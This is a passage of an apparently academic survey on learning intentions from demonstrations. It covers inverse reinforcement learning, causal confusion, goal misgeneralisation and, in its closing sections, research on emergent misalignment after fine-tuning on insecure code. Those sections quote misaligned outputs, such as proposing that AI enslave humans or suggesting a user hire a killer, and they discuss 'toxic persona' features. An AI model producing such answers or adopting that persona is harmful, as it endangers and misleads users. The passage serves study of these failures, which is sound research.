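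In the switch example, the learner might assume that nobody values having a drive rest on a cabinet for its own sake. That rules out the first pair in the opening table, so resting the drive there was either a means to an end or a mistake. If the demonstrator then says, "I forgot I had a free hand", the learner will probably conclude that it was a mistake. But to do so, the learner must also assume that what people say about their own mistakes is usually true; otherwise her remark is only another action to explain.

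Even if we could observe a demonstrator's reasoning, we would still need assumptions to interpret it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice, who has a strong poker hand, matches Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, or to flatter him by letting him win. They write a short program for each motive. In the first, Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if the chance is above half. In the second, she estimates it from Bob's confident manner and matches the bet if the chance is below half.

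Both programs make the same decision, but anyone who reads the code can tell them apart. But the reader has to trust that a variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance. A brain has no labelled variables, so a learner would need assumptions to interpret its parts.

### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the demonstrator's planner instead of having a developer specify it. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small mazes, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties and each step could slip sideways. One demonstrator planned perfectly, and five had a bias, such as looking only a few steps ahead or underestimating the risk of slipping. The other six were versions of these that made Boltzmann-style mistakes.

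A neural network served as the planner, producing a policy when given a maze and a reward function. The researchers could also run training in the other direction to find rewards that would explain a policy. In one version, they trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. In the other, which had no known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

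For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann demonstrator and kept it fixed. They scored each method by how much of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the inferred rewards:

| How the learner models the planner | Average over all 12 | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
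| Assumes Boltzmann | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learns it, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Learns it with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Assumes optimal, exact calculation instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either fixed model, but Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighed this benefit, since an exact calculation scored 98.1% for the optimal demonstrator. The exact calculation also did better than the learned planners for all five biased demonstrators without noise, scoring between 87.5% and 98.9%. The full results are more mixed, because it did so badly with some noisy demonstrators that its average was well below that of either learned planner.

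The version with no starting assumption shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. It predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions in new mazes with 72.4% accuracy, the highest of any method, while the version that started from a perfect planner reached 63.6%. But the rewards inferred with no starting assumption were almost useless and the worst in the table, so a developer who checked only the predictions would have chosen them.

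The successful versions had advantages that a robot may not have. The demonstrators planned the same way in every maze, while real people probably have different biases in different tasks. The learner also saw thousands of demonstrations, none from a person. A robot with one recording of someone at a docking station would need to get its model of human mistakes from another source.

If the learner does know the demonstrator's bias, the bias can be useful. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person choosing whether to pass near a hole to reach a reward. A rational person avoids the hole no matter which reward is larger, so her choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the learner which one she prefers.

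### How much a wrong model matters

No model of human planning will be completely accurate, so a developer needs to know which errors are tolerable. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for learners with unlimited data. They determine when the inferred reward function is sure to have the same best policies as the true one, and when it is sure to rank all policies in the same order.

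A learner that assumes an optimal demonstrator is not guaranteed to identify the best policies or rank all policies correctly if that assumption is wrong in any way. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model still identifies the best policies if the demonstrator gives every action some probability and chooses the best actions most often in every state, even if her mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula. It is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if her mistakes do follow the formula, although it can have the wrong value of β.

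Systematic mistakes mislead the learner when they are common enough to look like preferences. Suppose the demonstrator wants only to set the switch. If she uses her free hand 60% of the time and puts the drive down the other 40%, the learner will correctly infer that using the free hand is better. But if habit makes her put the drive down 60% of the time, the learner will wrongly infer that she prefers to put it down.

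Skalse and Abate's learner can tolerate a wrong β because it knows how often the demonstrator takes each action in every state. In the free-hand scene from the discussion of probability, the learner had only one recording and couldn't tell whether the detour was the demonstrator's usual choice or a rare slip, so whether it favored S or T depended on β.

Both guarantees fail for every standard model if the learner has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about what actions do. The discount factor matters because potential shaping is harmless only under the discount factor used to calculate it. Skalse and Abate found this surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

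These results are all-or-nothing, but a slightly wrong discount factor might do little harm. To measure the error, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. They remove the differences due to potential shaping and redistribution, scale what remains to a standard size, and halve the distance between the results. Two reward functions have a distance of 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Opposite reward functions have a distance of 1, unless they rank all policies equally.

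Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. For example, suppose a demonstrator puts a drive in tray A 50.5% of the time and in tray B 49.5% of the time, and a slight bias that the learner doesn't know about reverses these figures. Each figure changes by only one percentage point, but the learner now infers the opposite preference, at a distance of 1.

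Whether such an error matters depends on why the choice was close. The robot's mistake does her little harm if she hardly cares which tray she uses, but it could do her a lot of harm if she cares a great deal and is very careless. The result also shows only what can happen, so a developer can't use it to predict how large the error will usually be. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites *Human irrationality* as experimental evidence that wrong models can cause large errors and that making the model more accurate reduces them.

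### What background knowledge changes

Armstrong and Mindermann's result depends on allowing any function to be the planner, treating behaviour as the only evidence, and using simplicity alone to choose among the planner-reward pairs that fit. These conditions don't hold for the learners described earlier. CERIL's knowledge base contains a limited set of intentions, and none of them is to do exactly what the demonstrator did or to fail at setting a switch. Rational Inverse Reasoning assumes that the demonstrator tends to be efficient, and it gets its candidate goals from a model trained on human text.

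For ordinary tasks, this knowledge is probably enough to exclude the degenerate pairs. Most people would readily accept that someone who sets a switch isn't trying to avoid setting it. But a learner can't check the assumptions that exclude those pairs from the demonstrations alone, because every pair in the argument fits the demonstrations perfectly.

Background knowledge helps less when reasonable people would disagree about whether an action was a mistake. A technician who always puts a drive down before touching a switch may be following an inefficient habit, or she may think the extra care is worth the time. Someone has to decide whether the robot should copy her caution or correct it, and a simpler description of her behaviour won't settle that question.

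## Separating explanations that predict different behaviour

More evidence about a demonstrator's intention helps only if the remaining explanations lead to different actions in scenes the robot will encounter. The learner can check this without the demonstrator, using only the explanations and a planner.

### Comparing behaviour in new scenes

The learner starts by making a set of test scenes, changing details of the demonstration such as what the robot is holding or which surfaces are clear. It then plans what the robot would do in each scene under each remaining explanation. Explanations that lead to the same actions in every test scene go into one group, and the learner notes the scenes in which the groups differ. For explanations S and T in the switch example, four scenes give this result:

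| Test scene | Robot that learned S | Robot that learned T |
|---|---|---|
| No free hand, cabinet clear | Puts the drive on the cabinet, presses the switch, picks the drive up | The same |
| No free hand, cabinet covered | Puts the drive on the table, presses the switch, picks the drive up | Can't carry out its first intention |
| One hand holds the drive, the other is free | Presses the switch with the free hand | Puts the drive on the cabinet, presses the switch, picks the drive up |
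| Both hands empty, drive in its slot | Presses the switch | Pulls the drive out, puts it on the cabinet, presses the switch, picks the drive up |

A robot needs the correct explanation unless it always starts with its hands full and the cabinet clear, in which case either explanation works.

If several plans are equally good, the learner should compare the whole set of best plans, since a planner may by chance return a different one on each run. Planning also takes time, so it makes sense to narrow the list of explanations first. Testing all 8,192 explanations of the "UM" blocks in even four scenes would require 32,768 plans.

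Two explanations that agree in every test scene may still differ in an untested one. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) use a stricter definition for reward functions, calling two of them behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions do and whatever the discount factor.

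When rewards depend only on the state, the learner can test whether two reward functions are equivalent by shifting and scaling each so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The two are equivalent exactly when the results match. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and rewards of 10, 20, 30 and 40 both become 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

This definition is stricter than many robots need. In the chute example, one person wants the drive in either tray and the other wants it in tray A. The definition treats their reward functions as different, although both lead to the same behaviour until the chute wears down.

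### The discarded drive

For the demonstration in which a drive ended up in a bin, CERIL's shortest explanations differed only in whether the person meant to discard the drive or move it to a free spot. Katz calls such differences "inconsequential". His trials varied the spare drives, the occupied slots and the red lights, and both explanations predict the same behaviour under changes of that kind.

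A scene without a bin might separate the two explanations. In CERIL's knowledge base, discarding an object always ends at the bin, while moving it can also end on other surfaces. A robot that had learned "discard the drive" would have to stop, because it would have nowhere to put a faulty drive. A robot that had learned "move the drive to a free spot" might leave it on top of the dock, if it took that surface as the counterpart of the missing bin. In some of Katz's other demonstrations, the spare drives are on top of the dock, so the robot could later install the faulty drive as a spare.

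CERIL tries its remaining explanations in an arbitrary order until it can plan one of them. If it couldn't find a plan for discarding the drive, it would go on to try moving it, even though that failure would be a good reason to stop. CERIL might not get that far, because Katz designed its object matching for scenes in which every object the demonstrator handled has a counterpart. But any learner that falls back on whichever explanation it can carry out has the same weakness.

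### How long a goal can stay hidden

Depending on the scene, two explanations may predict different behaviour from the first action or only near the end. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced a measure of this called worst-case distinctiveness, which is the largest number of steps someone can take while still following an optimal plan for at least two different goals.

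Keren and colleagues give the example of an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic flights and one for international. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn towards either gate, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A single barrier in front of the entrance reduces it to 0, because the passenger's first step must then be to the left or right. The barrier makes neither route longer, as they require of any such change.

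In the switch example, we can treat S and T as two goals. In the original scene, the best plans for S and T are identical, so the measure is 3, the length of the whole recording. When the hands are empty and the drive is in its slot, the measure is 0, because the plans differ from the first action, which is either pressing the switch or pulling out the drive. A developer can calculate these numbers before asking for another demonstration.

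To find the value for two goals, Keren and colleagues have a planner work out a joint plan for two imaginary agents that start together, each with its own goal. Each shared step gets a small discount, so the planner keeps the agents together as long as possible, but the total discount is too small to justify a detour. In the airport, one gate is only six steps away, so the agents can share at most six steps, and a discount below one-sixth of a step for each can't add up to a whole step. With more than two goals, the planner repeats this for every pair and takes the largest result.

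Keren and colleagues also searched for actions to block in four kinds of planning problem, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Their better method found an improvement in 9% to 47% of problems, depending on the kind. Changing the environment therefore does not always help, at least when every goal must stay as easy to reach as before.

The measure assumes that people follow optimal plans, that actions have deterministic outcomes, and that the observer sees everything. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* drops the last assumption by counting the steps until the observed part of the behaviour reveals the goal, and it improves a design by choosing where to put sensors. But if a demonstrator wanders or makes mistakes, her goal can still remain hidden for longer than the measure predicts. The calculation also covers only the goals on the developer's list.

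### Demonstrations in chosen scenes

If the demonstrator repeats the switch task with the drive in both hands, her actions are again equally likely under S and T. The odds in favour of S therefore stay at 20 to 1, even after a hundred such recordings.

Now suppose she starts with empty hands and only presses the switch. If someone with the intentions in T carries out all three 90% of the time, the probability of this recording is at most 0.1 under T, compared with about 0.99 under S. The odds in favour of S rise from 20 to 1 to about 200 to 1, so one recording in a well-chosen scene separates the two explanations better than any number of recordings in the old scene.

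Amin and Singh studied this kind of evidence for reward functions. Their learner chooses a series of environments, observes what the demonstrator does in each, and keeps only the reward functions that fit every observation.

They divide the ambiguity into two types. Representational ambiguity covers changes of unit or starting point, as well as constant rewards, which fit any behaviour. No experiment can remove it. Experimental ambiguity arises when two different reward functions both fit the behaviour observed so far, and observing the demonstrator in a new environment may remove it. In the chute example, a developer could change the chute's odds and see whether the demonstrator still uses it.

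Amin and Singh prove that if the learner can change the effects of actions however it likes, it can remove all removable experimental ambiguity with a small number of experiments, which grows only logarithmically. Repeated halving gives an idea of why. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, and the learner wants to know how much the demonstrator values tray A. It can offer her a choice between tray A for certain and a device that gives the best or worst outcome with equal chance. Her choice reveals whether tray A is worth more than 0.5 to her. If the learner then sets the device's chance of giving the best outcome to the midpoint of the remaining range each time, each choice halves that range, and ten choices narrow it to less than a thousandth.

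Some environments, such as a server room, are much harder to rebuild than a maze for a mouse. Amin and Singh show that when a learner must choose from a fixed set of environments, repeatedly picking the most informative one is within logarithmic factors of the best strategy. They assume that the demonstrator acts optimally in every environment. This may be least realistic in the unusual environments that separate explanations best, since people tend to make more mistakes on unfamiliar tasks.

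*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends this approach to a series of tasks, with the aim of acting well in new ones. It also discusses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a person and a robot act together and the person can actively resolve the robot's uncertainty. If they stay in one environment, the reward function still can't be fully identified.

### Demonstrators who are teaching

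A person may choose informative actions without anyone changing the scene. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first published in 2016, compared people who were showing a task to someone else with people who were just doing it. In their model, the probability that a teacher with reward function R chooses a demonstration is

P(demonstration | R) ∝ P(R | demonstration)^α

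The probability on the right is the one an observer would assign to R if the demonstrator were simply doing the task. The parameter α determines how strongly the teacher favours informative demonstrations.

In the first experiment, 59 participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. A participant who moved right and then up to reach one goal seemed at first to be heading for another in the lower right corner, while moving up first avoided the confusion. For each of the two goals where the model predicted a difference, participants who were demonstrating the task took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were just doing it.

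In the second experiment, 58 participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or costly. Participants who were showing the task went out of their way to cross safe colours, and some moved back and forth between them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for participants who were not showing the task.

Ho and colleagues then gave the recordings to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program that assumed nobody was teaching. It still learned the true rewards better from the people who were showing. However, the researchers had prevented the program from assigning a positive reward to any coloured tile. Without that restriction, it might have inferred that people moved back and forth because they liked the tiles.

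The opposite mistake is to treat someone as a teacher when she is only doing the task. To see its effect, suppose that two routes to a goal are equally short, one over white tiles and one over purple. Someone doing the task takes either route with equal chance if purple is safe, and takes the white route 98% of the time if purple is costly. A learner that starts with even odds sees her take the white route:

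| Learner's assumption | Probability that purple is costly |
|---|---|
| She is doing the task | 66% |
| She is teaching, α = 1 | 78% |
| She is teaching, α = 5 | Over 99% |

A teacher would probably have crossed the purple tiles if they were safe, so a learner that assumes it is being taught treats a path that misses them as a warning. If she was only crossing the room, the learner has no reason to be more confident that the tiles are dangerous. Ho and colleagues didn't test what happens when a learner mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching. Unless the learner knows that a recording was made for teaching, it seems safer to assume that the person was just doing the task, because a standard program that makes this assumption can still benefit from teaching it doesn't recognise.

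### Instructions about what matters

A few words can sometimes replace another demonstration. CERIL lets users name a new skill, such as Katz's example "discard-bad-drive". A person would take this name as evidence that the demonstrator meant to dispose of the drive, but CERIL uses it only as a label. If two explanations remain, CERIL stores both under that label as alternative methods.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses instructions to decide which parts of a scene a reward function should depend on. The robot carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe each state. A language model, GPT-4o, marks each number as relevant or irrelevant to the instruction. For "stay away from the laptop", it should mark only the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant.

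During training, the program adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises the reward function if its score changes. The total to minimise is

(how poorly the rewards explain the demonstrations) + λ × (how much irrelevant numbers change the rewards)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but the learner could then never recover from a wrong mark. In simulation, deletion worked poorly with GPT-4o's marks, while the penalty still helped.

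An earlier method that used the instructions without marks needed, on average, 4.7 times as many simulated demonstrations to do as well. Hwang and colleagues also collected 1,200 demonstrations from two experts on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. They measured how far each method's chosen movement fell short of the best one available. The average shortfall was 44.8% smaller with GPT-4o's marks than with the earlier method, and 59.4% smaller with perfect marks.

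In the switch example, "set the switch" would probably lead the language model to mark the drive's position as irrelevant. That counts against T, which rewards having the drive on the cabinet. But such marks can't separate two explanations that depend on the same features. In the chute example, both reward functions depend on which tray the drive is in, so the demonstrator would have to say something like "either tray is fine".

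Instructions can also be ambiguous. Hwang and colleagues tested commands such as "stay away", which doesn't name an object, and "table", which doesn't say what to do about it. They gave another language model, GPT-5, the command, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked it to complete the command in a way that explained the difference. GPT-4o then marked the relevant numbers:

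| Instruction | Marked numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that it marked |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Completed by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

GPT-5's suggestions included the correct command 76.4% of the time, in a fairly easy test that covered only six preferences with one relevant feature each. Hwang and colleagues trained the reward functions on the most accurate of five rounds of suggestions, but a robot in use wouldn't be able to identify that round.

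The method interprets the command and the demonstration in light of each other. If someone says "stay away" while moving the mug away from both the laptop and the table, neither the words nor the movement shows whether to avoid the laptop, the table, or both. In such cases, GPT-5 is prompted to give every interpretation that fits, which exposes the ambiguity but doesn't resolve it.

### Asking about particular features

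A robot can also ask for the evidence it lacks. A person might show a robot how to carry coffee, always keeping the cup upright but passing a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposes Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, a method for noticing such cases and asking about them.

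The method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations, some of which take the feature into account and some of which ignore it. It uses the comparison to calculate which features the person most probably neglected. The robot then says that it is uncertain how to handle those features and asks for demonstrations that focus on them. When it learns from all the demonstrations together, it relies on the new ones for the features it asked about and on the old ones for the rest.

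In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, and could ask for up to five more. It generally learned the true reward faster when it asked about the features it had identified than when it asked about features chosen at random. The gain varied, and was small when the demonstrations had neglected only the cup's height above the table, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too.

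Merker and colleagues also tested the questions on 12 people with a real robot arm. In one condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first showed how it would do the task, and in the third, it named the feature it was unsure about. Naming the feature improved the learned reward function by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test movements. The other two conditions made it worse, by 0.018 and 0.016.

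The wording of the question doesn't account for all of this. Without the adjusted weights, the demonstrations given after the question named a feature also made the reward function worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions used the adjusted weights, they no longer differed significantly. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from adjusting the weights to reflect what the new demonstrations were about. Participants didn't find the question that named a feature less work, and only five of the 12 preferred it, as many as preferred to see the robot's own attempt.

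The robot's question was also ambiguous. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance, and others kept the mug as far away as they could. The spread in participants' distances was more than twice as large as when the robot asked for demonstrations without saying what it was uncertain about, and more than four times as large in the task about keeping away from a person. Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour.

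The robot in this study always named the right feature, so the results don't show how people respond to a mistaken question. Mistakes are likely when the original demonstrations are all alike. If a technician records the switch task ten times with the drive in both hands, she puts it on the cabinet every time. A method that treats low variation as a sign of importance will probably infer that the cabinet matters to her, so the robot won't ask about it.

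The robot also can't ask about a feature that isn't on its list. In the simulations with extra objects on the table, a language model removed the features it classified as irrelevant before the robot looked for neglected ones. This avoids pointless questions, but if the model removes a feature that someone cares about, the robot won't ask her about it.

A question about intentions can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the demonstrator had a free hand but put the drive down because she didn't trust a one-handed grip. The robot asks whether she wanted the drive on the cabinet or needed a hand for the switch. She will probably choose the second answer because it is closer to the truth. A robot with a free gripper would then hold the drive in one gripper and press the switch with the other, taking the risk she was trying to avoid. If the robot had asked "Why did you put the drive down?", she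 could have mentioned the grip, and the robot could have added that explanation to its list.

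## How neural policies settle ambiguous demonstrations

Behaviour cloning trains a neural network by changing its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that make the demonstrated actions more probable. Training produces one setting of the weights, and so one policy rather than a list of explanations, although many other settings would fit the recordings equally well.

Suppose a technician records the switch task a hundred times, always with the drive in both hands. One possible network puts the drive on the cabinet only when it has no free hand, as explanation S implies. Another always puts it there, as T implies. Both predict every recorded action, so they get the same training score. The technician may get either one, depending on the network's architecture, the training procedure, the random starting weights and anything the network learned earlier. Researchers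 call the systematic part of this influence inductive bias, a tendency to reach some solutions more readily than others that fit the data just as well.

A network's inductive bias determines which explanation of a demonstration it learns, as a parsimony criterion would, but no one has stated that bias explicitly. To find out whether the network learned S or T, a developer has to test it in a scene where the two call for different actions.

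### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two networks trained on recordings of a person driving. The first is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second is trained on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

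The light is an effect of braking, but it predicts braking very well, since a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. Suppose a recording has 3,000 frames, and the driver brakes ten times for 30 frames each. A network that brakes exactly when the light is already on gets two frames wrong per stop, the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, so it is right in 99.3% of frames. Once the network is in control, though, only its own braking could turn the light on, so the car never brakes.

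In experiments on five simulated tasks, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the network's input. In Pong and two other video games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Networks given the previous action had more information than those without it, yet they needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions in new recordings more accurately but scored lower when they played.

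De Haan and colleagues also cite another group's test in the game Grand Theft Auto V. Two otherwise identical networks learned to drive, one with the car's recent path as an extra input and one without:

| Input | Perplexity on new recordings (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

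The network that predicted the recordings less well drove better on all three measures, although the collision counts varied widely. A developer who chose between the two networks by prediction score would therefore pick the one that drove worse. These results don't show how often deployed systems fail for this reason, because de Haan and colleagues added the misleading input to their own tasks themselves, and the extra input in the driving test may have also done harm in other ways.

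De Haan and colleagues' remedy returns to an explicit list of the sets of features that the expert might be responding to. If the network sees n features, there are 2ⁿ such sets. They train a single network with a random set of features hidden each time and an input that shows which ones are hidden, so that it can act as the policy for any set. To find the right set, the learner can either try out different policies and compare the total reward each one earns, or query the expert on what to do in the states where the policies disagree most.

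In the two tasks without images, trying out policies identified the true causes within tens of attempts. In two of the three video games, it restored the network's performance to its level without the added number. Asking the expert helped in the simpler tasks but not in the games. Either way, the learner needs information beyond the original recordings, because every set of candidate causes that includes a good predictor fits them.

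*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) objects that the complexity of this method grows exponentially with the number of features. The 30 features used for Pong form over a billion possible sets. De Haan and colleagues avoid testing them all by estimating a separate score for each feature, which works only if the features' contributions roughly add up. The method also requires each feature to stand for one thing. When they mixed the three inputs of the simplest task together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 when the method used trial runs and from −140 to −165 when it queried the expert.

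### Following the partner

The driving network relied on the wrong cue and became useless, but a network can also keep its skills and apply them to the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world that has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which changes each time. The agent gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, so watching the partner was quicker than finding the order by trial and error.

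The researchers then gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner around the obstacles just as skilfully, collecting one penalty after another, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its inputs included its own rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

"Visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner" call for the same behaviour as long as the partner visits them in the right order. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when training favours behaviour that fits the intended goal, but the agent competently pursues a different goal in a new situation. The definition concerns only behaviour and doesn't require the network to contain a representation of a goal. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which they count as a loss of skill rather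 than goal misgeneralisation.

This agent learned partly from reward, but another of Shah and colleagues' examples uses demonstrations without reward. They gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3. Every expression had exactly two unknowns, and the program always asked the user for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when it had to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" The examples fit both "ask for the values you don't know" and "always ask something before answering". The prompt also included a written instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, but this didn't prevent the error.

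The best-known case of goal misgeneralisation, CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues, 2022), used rewards rather than demonstrations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how the agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training prevented this. Variety helps only if developers foresee what will vary. Another approach is to train against worst-case regret.

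These cases matter for safety because the failures occurred even though the feedback was correct throughout. They also show that a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that breaks down. They are weak evidence of how likely such failures are, since Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce them. The theory attributes the goal a network learns to inductive bias and chance, but it does not predict which goal that will be.

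### Insecure code and the teaching control

Fine-tuning a language model on example answers is behaviour cloning with text. The request serves as the observation and the answer as the action, and training makes the example answers more likely.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. According to laSexta's news report on the study, *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, the original model hardly ever wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested that a user tired of her husband hire a killer. The researchers called this spread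 from a narrow task to unrelated ones emergent misalignment.

Such rates depend heavily on the questions asked. Follow-up studies often use eight open-ended questions from the original work, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", which leave plenty of room for malicious answers. A rate of 20% on these questions shows that the behaviour spreads, but it isn't an estimate of how often ordinary users would see it.

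Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe two further training sets that the original study used as controls:

| Training set | User's request | Assistant's answer | Broad misalignment in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Insecure code, without warning | Yes |
| Secure | Ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Teaching | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

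The insecure and teaching sets contain identical answers, so the code alone can't account for the difference. The requests differ, which changes why an assistant might write such code. Someone who hands over flawed code without mentioning the flaws is careless or malicious, but giving it to a teacher who asked for it is helpful. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching set has no broad effect because the assistant's answers make sense without malicious intentions.

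The control resembles the switch example, where putting the drive down is strong evidence for T only if the demonstrator has a free hand.

Dubiński and colleagues later repeated the teaching control with a newer model, GPT-4.1. The rate of misaligned answers was again close to zero on the standard questions, but it rose to 7.1% when the same questions included a note about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. The note had almost no effect on GPT-4o, whose rate was 0.3%.

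The GPT-4.1 result fits poorly with the idea that the model inferred a helpful purpose. If it had learned to help teachers, misaligned answers should be least likely in a classroom context. In this model, the teaching requests seem to have tied part of the bad behaviour to a context instead of preventing it. The evidence still shows that both the request and the answer affect what a model learns from an example.

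### Whether the general solution is simpler

At least two policies fit the insecure-code examples. A narrow one writes insecure code but is otherwise a normal assistant, and a general one is malicious on every subject. The training score can't distinguish them, because fine-tuning scores only the answers, given the requests, and all the requests were about code. The Bayesian Occam's razor, which favoured "powers of two" over "even numbers", doesn't help either, because neither policy has to predict what users will ask.

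Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the general and narrow solutions directly. According to the summary by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they found that, by measures of efficiency and stability, the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one. Broadly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights is enough to fit the examples, and stable if it still fits them after the weights are slightly disturbed.

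Zhang and colleagues tried another way to find a narrow solution. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the training step size changed over time, and looked for a run that fitted the advice equally well but behaved better on other questions. No run stood out, and apparent differences shrank as they collected more test answers. Usually, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more misaligned it was elsewhere. But the search covered one model and one dataset and varied only the step sizes, so other methods may still find a narrow solution.

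This is a preference for parsimony in the sense that training favours the solution that requires the least change from the network's starting point. In English, "write insecure code" is about as short as "be malicious", but the general solution requires little change because the network had already learned about malice from human text before fine-tuning. A knowledge-base author achieves the same effect when she gives a routine of three intentions a single name, so that it counts as one.

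Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found some direct evidence for a ready-made concept of this kind. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, 2.1 million of them in GPT-4o. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice, then turned each one up or down. The most influential feature, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned when turned up and suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models when turned down.

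Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, so it conveys far less information than a written answer. From this they infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the network already represents it.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of persona features in four models with public weights. Adjusting single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. When they searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

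The variety of examples also matters. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that models trained on 500 different examples showed little misalignment, while those trained on 6,000 showed a lot. One possible reason is that a network can memorise a few hundred answers individually, but a general rule becomes the simpler way to fit thousands.

Other findings suggest that the preference isn't a fixed property of a network. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares adjusting all of a model's weights with training a small add-on on the same examples, and describes emergent misalignment as conditional on the method. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of it. These results are hard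 to reconcile with a single persona feature causing every case, although a feature may work well in the models that Wang and colleagues studied and less well in others.

Even if a model firmly preferred the general solution, that would not make it the right interpretation of the examples. A developer who accidentally fine-tunes a model on flawed code wants neither the general solution nor the narrow one, while a developer who does it for research wants the narrow one.

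### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the idea behind the teaching control into a training method. They add a one-sentence instruction to the training examples to show the trait they don't want the model to pick up, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

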